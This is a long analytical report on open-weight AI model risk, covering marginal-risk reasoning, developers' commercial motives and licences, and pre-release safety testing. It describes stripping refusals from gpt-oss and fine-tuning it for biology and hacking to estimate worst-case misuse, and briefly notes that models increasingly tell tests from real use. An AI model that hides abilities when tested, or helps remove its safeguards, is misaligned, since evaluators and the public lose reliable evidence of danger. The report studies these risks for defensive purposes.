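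| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Do open models help scammers get past those defences? | Not covered |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risk | Could better filters, perhaps using AI, keep up? | Partly: some AI-based defences, but not whether more are needed |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What if writing emails was already cheap? | Not covered |

The steps on defences can change the conclusion. A model may write a flawless scam email, but if a filter would block the email regardless of who or what wrote it, publishing the model adds little harm. If writing was never what limited scammers, making it easier won't help them much either.

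Kapoor and colleagues found larger gaps in a 2023 study of biological weapons by Anjali Gopal and colleagues. The study clearly described the threat that people without training could obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. But it didn't compare the model's information with what is on the internet, or examine how someone might attempt such an attack without AI. It discussed some obstacles, such as how few people have the necessary laboratory skills, but left out controls on buying materials. It proposed legal liability and market-based insurance without evidence that they would work.

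Two other studies, published in January 2024 by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, did compare language models with the internet alone. They found that the models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. By August 2025, however, the best models, some of them open-weight, scored within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A test score doesn't show that a novice could carry out an attack, but the 2024 studies tested much weaker models.

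### What the six steps found

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception, by David Thiel and colleagues, examined computer-generated child abuse imagery. They found that photorealistic computer-generated imagery had made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, traced most of the computer-generated imagery to the open model Stable Diffusion, and explained why watermarks and other defences were failing.

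Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats themselves. They found that open models added considerable risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but fine-tuned models let people without skill produce them. The image generators already ran on ordinary laptops, so it was too late to withdraw them, though hosting sites could still remove variants made for abuse.

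They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI as well. In one example, they gave faulty code to ChatGPT, which is closed, and to Llama 2, and both identified the same memory error. But this conclusion depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A developer would have to recheck those assumptions for each new generation of models.

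The method can therefore count against openness as well as for it. A study that leaves out a step hasn't demonstrated an increase in risk, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean the risk is low. The six steps make clear what evidence is missing, but what a developer should do in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof.

The method is also not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits or to count what people lose when a developer withholds one. It can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside scenarios in which AI takes control, a possibility that had worried Alexander in 2015.

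### The American government's conclusion

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on AI models with widely available weights. The NTIA, the agency responsible, asked for public comments, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report also used marginal risk, partly to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems that are just as dangerous. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons.

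The law firm Akin Gump (2024) summarized the NTIA's conclusion as a recommendation that the government should not restrict open model weights. The NTIA gave that advice for the time being, but said the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

To change its advice, the NTIA would have needed evidence that open models added a serious risk beyond what closed models and other technologies already posed. It did not say exactly how much added risk would be enough, but it recommended that the government develop indicators and thresholds, test models against them, and consider restricting access if the danger grew. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, this delay is roughly the time the government has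 to prepare before anyone can download a similar one.

The NTIA itself pointed out a weakness in the plan. Without better research and monitoring, evidence that justified a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability already existed or was public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, which has also shortened the warning time.

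### Ten small increases

Even perfect measurements of marginal risk would leave another problem. Each published model becomes part of what is "already available" when someone assesses the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to the boil.

Suppose expected harm starts at 100 units and ten successive releases each raise it by 10% over its previous level.

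| After release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% |

The total reaches about 259 units, or 2.6 times the starting level. If a rule forbade any release that raised harm by more than 25%, all ten would pass. But a developer who went straight to the tenth model would reach the same total and fail by a wide margin. Each release also adds more harm than the one before, from 10 units for the first to almost 24 for the tenth.

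The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can pass the marginal-risk test by moving at the same speed in smaller steps. It adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

A commenter on the post objected that risks don't always add up in this way, using AI escaping control as an example. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is then about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction. But the example also shows that marginal risk can be a poor guide to the overall danger, because the third developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

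The table does not account for improvements in defences. If better filters, security updates and policing cut the harm by 10% after each release, then after ten releases it would be about 10% below where it started. A series of small increases is therefore dangerous only if harm grows faster than society's defences improve, and comparing each model only with the one before cannot show whether that is happening.

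### When a rival's model becomes the baseline

An open release can also affect the safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published AI company safety policies referred, openly or by implication, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The company had to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

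Meta's policy counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither model counts, because the catastrophe could occur with the other.

The reasoning behind such policies is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if criminals know that the less protected model exists, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Switching can also be difficult, since a person who can use a chatbot may not be able to run a large open model. And the reasoning fails for accidents such as bad medical advice, where the harm grows with the number of people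 using poorly protected models.

They compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine owner can argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A small marginal risk may therefore explain why one company's restraint would achieve little, but it doesn't show that the company is blameless.

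### Possible repairs and their costs

The most direct solution is to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they use a fixed or a moving baseline. It recommends that developers state which one they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

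A fixed baseline would reveal the 159% increase in the table, but it would also hold the tenth developer responsible for harm that the first nine had caused. If the tenth developer withheld its model, the total would still be about 236 units instead of 259. Total risk is also much harder to estimate than the difference between two models, because catastrophes are rare. An assessor could report both the increase since 2023, to show whether the total risk is acceptable, and the increase over existing models, to show what a particular release would change.

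A government could instead limit how fast total risk rises. *marginal risk is bs* mentions such a limit, though its author hadn't seen anyone propose one. Somebody would have to divide the permitted increase among developers in different countries, or the first to publish could use all of it.

Shared standards would need less central control. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more advanced models, with some weights available only to verified users. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with existing models, a comparison they call "a moving target". But they report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations, so a voluntary standard may bind only the developers who were already careful.

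The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Open releases that surpassed them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit. This would concentrate effort where there is least experience, but the baseline would still move because closed models keep improving too. The framework also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. Assessors would have to start making that comparison before any of these fixes could work.

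### The objection that open models would always be behind

If a developer may publish a model only when it adds almost nothing to existing risks, the safest time to publish is after a closed model with the same abilities has appeared. An August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary on precaution objects that companies were adopting this as an unspoken rule, keeping their frontier models closed and releasing only less capable ones openly. It argues that this would lead to "digital feudalism", in which hospitals, small businesses and public agencies have to rent the best AI from a handful of companies and can never inspect it.

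The commentary argues for a strong but not absolute presumption that powerful models should be open. Under this presumption, a government should restrict them only if it has confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that it can't reduce through less burdensome measures. Such measures include having banks block suspicious payments and companies that synthesise DNA control what they sell. The commentary argues that people wouldn't accept speculation as a reason to limit electricity or the web, and shouldn't accept it as a reason to limit AI. It does allow for a requirement that developers obtain outside evaluations before release and document their decision.

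This is a fair objection to a test that counts only added harm, because such a test ignores what people gain from having a leading model of their own. It is less convincing as an objection to all delay. An open model that arrives six months after its closed equivalent is still useful to a hospital, and developers can use those months to learn what people try to do with the closed model. The loss from waiting depends on how long the delay is and whether it ends. A developer could limit that loss by announcing in advance what evidence would lead it to publish.

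The demand for confident evidence also conflicts with the NTIA's warning that the evidence may come too late. A government can wait for signs of harm from a closed model and then order the company to withdraw it, but the first clear evidence against an open model may be the harm itself, after the weights are already on thousands of computers.

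## Why developers open or close their models (2023–2026)

Most developers are companies, and a release that ruins one company's business can help another's. A company that publishes a model, or refuses to, may be weighing the possible harm, but it is also weighing the money. Its stated reasons therefore need to be set beside what it earns from the choice. In late 2026 the main developers stood roughly as follows:

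| Developer | What it publishes | Reason it gives | Conditions | What it earns from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and Ai2 (non-profits) | Weights, data and code | Research, safety and shared benefits | EleutherAI would hold back a model of a wholly new size | Scientific influence, but no sales |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Chinese companies) | Weights, including those of very large models | Z.ai: customers can't rely on closed American models | None at DeepSeek; special terms for large hosting firms at Moonshot | Access fees, cloud customers, investment and state support |
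| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, but not its stronger Muse Wonder | A few companies shouldn't control AI | Internal risk thresholds; special terms for large hosting firms | Cheaper AI for its own apps, and access fees |
| Mistral | Weights of models such as Mixtral | Signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights | None on Mixtral | Paid access and services |
| Nvidia | Nemotron models and much of their data | Safety, innovation and national independence | Permissive terms on many models | Chip sales |
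| OpenAI | gpt-oss, but not its strongest models | gpt-oss adds little to the risk from existing models | Tests before release | Access fees for the closed models |
| Google | Gemma, but not Gemini | Signed the same letter as Mistral | Rules on use for Gemma 1–3, none for Gemma 4 | Cloud and advertising income |
| Anthropic | No Claude weights | Nobody can withdraw weights after publication | Wants safety tests for all highly capable models | Access fees |

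Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo models, thinks more openness will make AI safer and more innovative in the long run, and that American science is losing influence because so much of the country's AI is closed. His personal reason is that open models offered a distinctive career to someone who wasn't an insider. A non-profit loses no sales when people copy its model, but someone still has to pay to train it. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can write ordinary open-source software with little more than their own time, but training a model takes a lot of hardware and energy.

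RedMonk reports that China's government sees open-weight models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030 and subsidises the four Chinese companies through vehicles such as an $8 billion investment fund. Artzi doubts that outsiders can tell how independent these companies are. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, China's open-weight models grew from 4.5% of business use in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026, according to a report that RedMonk cites.

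Customers may also want open-weight models because nobody can recall them, a property that critics object to. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it couldn't practically check every user's nationality. The next day Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 and cited the order as proof that American models were unreliable. Z.ai's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

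Mistral, a French start-up, became known in 2023 for two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. In February 2024 it began selling a stronger model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights.

### Making a complement cheap

Lambert lists "commoditizing your complement", a programmers' term from a 2002 essay by the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky, among the commercial motives for open models. Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. A cheaper printer means more sales of ink, so a company that sells ink can profit by giving printers away. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so models are a complement to its main product.

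In an example with invented figures, customers pay $10 for each batch of AI work. The company that owns the model gets $6, and the other $4 pays for the chips. The chip seller keeps half of its $4 as profit. It then spends $200 million to train an equally good model and publishes the weights, so that customers pay only for the chips.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a batch | $10 | $4 |
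| Batches sold in a year | 100 million | 250 million |
| Chip seller's profit before training costs | $200 million | $500 million |
| Training costs | $0 | $200 million |
| Chip seller's profit after training costs | $200 million | $300 million |
| Model owner's income | $600 million | $0, unless it offers something better |

The chip seller ends up $100 million ahead if the lower price attracts enough business. It breaks even at 200 million batches and loses money below that. If another company had trained and published the model, the chip seller would have gained the full $300 million, so it has a reason to support open models whoever makes them and to oppose laws against them.

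Cheap models don't always help a chip seller, though. In January 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published the weights of an impressive model, Nvidia's market value temporarily fell by more than half a trillion dollars. One plausible explanation is that investors thought DeepSeek had shown how to do the same work with fewer chips. In the example, a model that needed half as many chips would earn the chip seller $1 a batch instead of $2, so customers would have to buy twice as many batches for the seller to earn the same amount.

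Nvidia has a second interest in open models. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia's big customers OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Artzi adds that if many smaller firms train and run models, perhaps none of them will be strong enough to develop its own chips.

Cloud companies rent out computers, so a popular free model can bring them customers. RedMonk sees this as part of why Alibaba and Google have invested so much in their models.

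Meta does not rent out computers on that scale and earns most of its money from advertising. But it uses AI throughout its apps, and it had already saved money by publishing the designs of its data-centre hardware. More suppliers began to build to those designs, and prices fell. According to The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away*, Zuckerberg put the savings in the billions and hoped that outsiders would likewise find ways to run Meta's models more cheaply.

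Zuckerberg also didn't want to depend on a competitor. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes his complaint that Apple's fees and rules had kept Meta from building better services. A widely shared open model would make it harder for one company to impose such rules on AI.

### Selling access

A company that sells access to a model has a reason to keep the weights private. Once it publishes them, any firm with enough chips can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. The developer has to recover the cost of training from that price, while its competitors don't. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

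Developers lose much less revenue by opening a model if few customers were paying for it. OpenAI and Google can give away gpt-oss and Gemma and still charge for their best models. A free model can also hurt competitors whose only product is a similar small model, as Altman suggested to OpenAI's board in 2022.

Some developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to it. Moonshot charges about half as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of comparable ability on one broad index. Tunguz, a venture investor, argues that Meta sells access below cost, at a subsidy of about $1.24 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so that it can train its next models on users' requests. That may explain Meta's low prices, but it doesn't explain why Meta would publish weights, since somebody who runs the model on their own computer sends Meta no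 data.

### Meta and OpenAI change places

By the time Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, OpenAI had already rejected its early openness as "just not wise" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Three years later, each company had reversed its position at least once.

In an April 2024 podcast, Mark Zuckerberg said he would be willing to give away even a model that cost $10 billion, if it passed safety tests and the release benefited everyone involved. The second condition could include Meta's own finances. In an essay that July, he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama cost Meta no revenue. Both his principles and Meta's interests favoured publication, so we can't tell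 from the essay which mattered more to him. His argument does imply that Meta would have weaker reasons for openness if it began selling access.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that competed with the best American ones. Days later, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release model weights. He replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it wasn't the highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025).

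Business reasons explain OpenAI's move back toward open models better than risk does. AI models had become more capable since OpenAI closed its own, which was, if anything, a reason for more caution. Fortune (2025) reported in April that business customers wanted models they could adapt and inspect, and that OpenAI found its closed approach harder to justify as its lead shrank. DeepSeek's release had reduced the marginal risk of an OpenAI release, because people who wanted to misuse an open model already had one, but Altman cited history and strategy as reasons for the change, not lower risk.

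In a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no particular danger or threshold in the passage, which VentureBeat reprinted. A month earlier, Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta had also announced a very large Llama model, Behemoth, but never released its weights.

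The letter could be sincere, since it concerns systems more capable than any Meta had published. But Meta had also just spent billions to catch up, which gave it more reason to sell the result. This evidence alone doesn't clearly favor either explanation.

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. It tested the model for dangerous abilities and defended the release by comparing gpt-oss with existing open models. Low risk can explain why OpenAI thought the release was acceptable, but not why it wanted to publish an open model after six years without one. The business reasons, seen in Altman's 2022 email and the competition from DeepSeek, explain that better.

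In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Anyone could use the model in Meta's AI app or on its website, but Meta offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this even more closed than the paid models of Meta's competitors. RedMonk reports that Meta described the model as "not suitable for open sourcing" but hoped to open later versions. By then the premise of the 2024 essay was out of date. Meta now charges outside developers for its Muse models, including a cent for each image from Muse Image. Meta closed its best model at about the time it began to sell access, which fits the essay's reasoning.

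Meta moved back towards openness that August, publishing Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, and promising to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. But Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would resume releasing only "some" open models.

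The larger model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta gave the model additional safety training and reported that it met the thresholds in the company's risk framework, but had not yet published the full evaluation report.

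Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a commercial explanation for Meta's return to open release. Meta had closed its models to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, but the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control over the models they used. The October timing also suggests a commercial motive. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Wonder, a stronger, closed model, three days before it opened Muse Spark. Meta therefore had a better product to sell when it gave the older one away.

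Risk could still have influenced the details of the release. Meta opened a later version with extra safety training, and other companies had published strong open models in the meantime, which lowered its marginal risk. Meta could therefore call the release safe, but the commercial facts explain why it wanted to release the model.

### Telling risk from business

The strongest models are usually both the most dangerous and the most profitable, so a company that cared only about safety would withhold many of the same models as one that cared only about money. A company's motives are easier to infer from how it releases models that are dangerous or profitable but not both.

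Old models are one such case, because withholding them prevents little misuse once people can freely download something equally capable. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's weights, although far better open models have been available for years. Anthropic offers its Claude models only through its own and its partners' servers, although Kimi K3 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and presumably more capable than Claude models from several years earlier. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold old models, since free ones would compete with the cheaper models they still sell. Developers may also worry that the weights would reveal methods they still use, or help competitors with distillation. RedMonk attributes some of the American companies' reluctance to publish weights to that fear.

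Anthropic declined to put its Mythos model on general sale in the spring of 2026 because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit security flaws. Selling access would not have required Anthropic to publish the weights, so protecting its product can't explain the decision. The announcement may have been good publicity, but turning down revenue is still better evidence of a real safety motive than refusing to publish weights, which also protects Anthropic's income.

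A developer can make its motives easier to judge by announcing its test for release in advance. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three levels of risk. If a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, Meta will release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to the lowest level, "moderate or lower". The framework applies to both open and closed releases, and covers only catastrophes that people could not cause without general-purpose AI. Meta can therefore less easily use competitors' models to justify releasing its own than it could under the earlier policy that Williams and colleagues criticised.

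Muse Spark Open passed its test, but this is weak evidence of Meta's motives, because a company that wanted to publish for commercial reasons would also welcome a pass. It would be much stronger evidence if Meta withheld a model it had promised to publish after the model failed. Under the framework, the chief AI officer or a director under him makes the decision, and the chief AI officer also has an interest in the success of Meta's models. In August Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria and check whether releases met them. It will be easier to believe that the criteria matter if the board ever blocks a profitable release.

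RedMonk thinks developers once delayed publishing model weights mainly for safety reviews and now do so mainly for commercial reasons. Chinese companies typically publish the weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies often take 100 days or more. Meta published some Llama models on the day it announced them but took 96 days to publish others. A delay gives testers more time, but it also keeps the company as the only seller for longer. To tell whether a delay was for safety or commercial reasons, outsiders would need to know what the developer tested in that time and whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

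Private documents are the best evidence of a developer's motives, but outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI's emails about recruitment and discouraging competitors became public only because Musk sued.

### What the licences require

A company's licence shows what it wants to protect after it has published the weights. Lambert's October 2026 comparison separates permissive licences from custom ones:

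| Terms | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permissive: use, change and sell the model, but keep the licence notice | DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 (MIT licence); gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and many Qwen models (Apache 2.0) |
| Separate agreement above a revenue threshold | Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open ($20 million, for firms that sell access to the model); MiniMax M3 ($20 million a year) |
| Security review above a revenue threshold | GLM-5.3 ($10 billion) |
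| Branding | "Built with Llama" for Llama 4; "Built with Muse"; the name "Kimi K3" on products with over 100 million users or $20 million a month |
| Rules on use | Llama, Muse, MiniMax M3, Gemma 1–3 |

The Linux Foundation has also written a permissive licence, OpenMDW, which covers weights, data and code together. Nvidia uses it for 19 models.

The revenue thresholds in Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal who runs the model at home owes Moonshot nothing, while a large hosting firm that monitors its customers must negotiate an agreement. The terms make sense as protection for Moonshot's sales, since they stop big competitors from freely selling access to a model that Moonshot paid to train. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published after a delay, has a security condition, but it applies only to very large companies.

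The rules on use do concern harm, but they have the same weaknesses as BLOOM's. The terms of the first three Gemma generations allowed Google to restrict use remotely, which it could hardly do to a copy on a computer without an internet connection. Lambert notes that almost no one has tested such terms in court, and that the branding rules have mostly been ineffective.

Some companies have loosened their licence terms, while others have tightened them. Google dropped its special terms for Gemma 4, while Moonshot made K3's terms stricter than K2's. Alibaba applied a standard open-source licence to a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters but put commercial restrictions on one with 2.4 trillion. Meta similarly gave Muse Glimmer the permissive Apache licence and Muse Spark Open a licence with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". Developers seem to put the fewest restrictions on models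 that are cheap to run and hard to charge much for. These models are usually also less dangerous, so size alone isn't enough to infer why a developer restricted a model, but a revenue threshold on the larger model suggests a commercial motive.

Even the permissive releases are not fully open. DeepSeek lets anyone use its weights for any purpose but has not published its training data. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for developers that also release data and code, and his examples are EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the community project Marin. He places Nvidia in between because it publishes much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

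### The charge of self-interest

Supporters of open models often say that closed developers use safety as a pretext. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg accused several of them of lobbying governments against open source to protect their revenue. When Anthropic didn't sign the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, the investor Bill Gurley wrote that open models compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks open models probably undermine the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also has a more specific grievance, because the White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model.

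Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting open models, which is a reason to check its claims carefully but doesn't make them false. Some of its conduct also doesn't fit the charge of self-interest well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for years that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and he replied to critics that he opposes a ban on open models, even though a ban would have removed many of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. He does support limits on distillation and on chip exports to China, which would also help Anthropic, so his position isn't free of self-interest.

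The Next Web found a more awkward inconsistency. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same ability. This is an argument from marginal risk, which developers of open models also use. The Next Web suggested Anthropic could reply that it wanted to sell access to a model it could still withdraw, whereas a published model can't be withdrawn. That is a good answer about control. But if an ability is already widely available, this counts in favour of an open release as well as a closed one, and Anthropic should accept the argument when a competitor makes it.

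Companies that praise openness have interests of their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that open models strengthen security, speed up innovation and let countries build their own AI. They would also bring Nvidia more customers. Replit, which builds its programming service on other companies' models, benefits when those models get cheaper, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices. Hugging Face earns its money from a site where people share models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI signed the July letter partly because it doesn't want the government to decide which models companies may offer. Artzi counts academics like himself among those with an interest, because open models are "a lifeline" for them.

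One can test these companies in the same way as the closed developers, by checking whether they also open what they sell. Nvidia gives away models but not its chip designs. Meta published designs for the servers it buys, but has closed its best model now that it sells access. These companies mostly open things they don't need to charge for, which would be a coincidence if they supported openness for its own sake.

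Both charges are largely right about motives, but neither settles the argument. Anthropic may profit from the claim that nobody can recall published weights, and Nvidia from the claim that outsiders need weights to do certain kinds of research, but both claims are true. Self-interest matters more when readers have to take a company's word for something, as with Meta's report that Muse Spark Open passed its tests. People who argue against their own interest deserve more trust. Solaiman, for example, worked for Hugging Face when she acknowledged the drawbacks of downloadable models.

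### Whether any large developer publishes everything

Every large developer limits what it releases or how others can use it. OpenAI, Google and Meta keep their best models closed, and Anthropic publishes no Claude weights. Nvidia holds back some data, while Moonshot and Alibaba restrict commercial use of their largest models.

DeepSeek comes closest among the companies, because it publishes large models under a licence without rules on use. But it withholds its data, and its past releases don't commit it to publishing the weights of its next model. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", and Meta showed how quickly a company can abandon that tactic when it made Muse Spark a closed model.

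Ai2 and EleutherAI publish weights, data and code, but on a much smaller scale, and EleutherAI makes an exception for models of an entirely new size. Ai2's Olmo models are well behind the strongest open-weight models, so Ai2 has not had to decide what to do with a model that might be dangerous.

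## Testing and safeguards before weights are published (2025–2026)

The maker of a closed model can test the product its customers will use, with the safeguards in place. People who download an open-weight model can remove the safeguards and train it further. To decide whether the risk of publishing is acceptable, its developer therefore also has to assess the most dangerous version that anyone is likely to make.

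Before 2025, developers rarely tested how dangerous a model could become if someone modified it after release. They usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI object that refusal rates describe only the version the developer ships. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, they tried to measure how dangerous it could become in the worst case.

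### OpenAI's worst-case test

The researchers modified gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the modified versions private. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They did not test for AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from being capable of it.

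They compared the altered versions with the open-weight models DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On a test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the estimated score of human experts. However, even the altered version did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Compared with o3, the altered version scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others.

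Altered gpt-oss generally scored highest in biology among the open-weight models, mostly by small margins. It had a clear lead on a new test built from 52 procedures that biologists with doctorates had used in their own labs. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's model.

The cybersecurity results were less worrying. On puzzles from hacking competitions, the altered version did little better than the original and worse than o3. In simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and training in hacking did little to fix them.

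Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI considered this finding when it decided to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers altered only their own model. The most harmful versions of the other models may be more capable than their scores suggest. However, the researchers had limited training material and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further with gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack.

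Good test results also become outdated quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic said that even extensive testing could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes this statement and the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that month that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

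### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). EleutherAI had argued in 2021 that secrecy gives no security. In this paper, its researchers looked for a way to publish a model openly while keeping some knowledge out of it.

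Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but some were trained on filtered text. A program first searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a second program, which could approve harmless ones. The second program used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

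The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, so the researchers removed questions whose answers other models could guess without being shown the question. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that showed them one answer at a time, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests outside biology.

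The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary further training, such as a business might do to adapt a model, didn't restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder for an attacker than running 10,000 training steps, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run more. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 producing the harmless questions and documents used in the team's experiments. Nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need for a real weapon.

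Filtering removes some useful knowledge, and general tests don't detect the loss. Some of the test questions concern viruses that doctors use in gene therapy to carry genes into cells. A model that can't answer them is safer but less useful to a medical researcher. The filters also discarded many harmless documents, although better filters could discard fewer.

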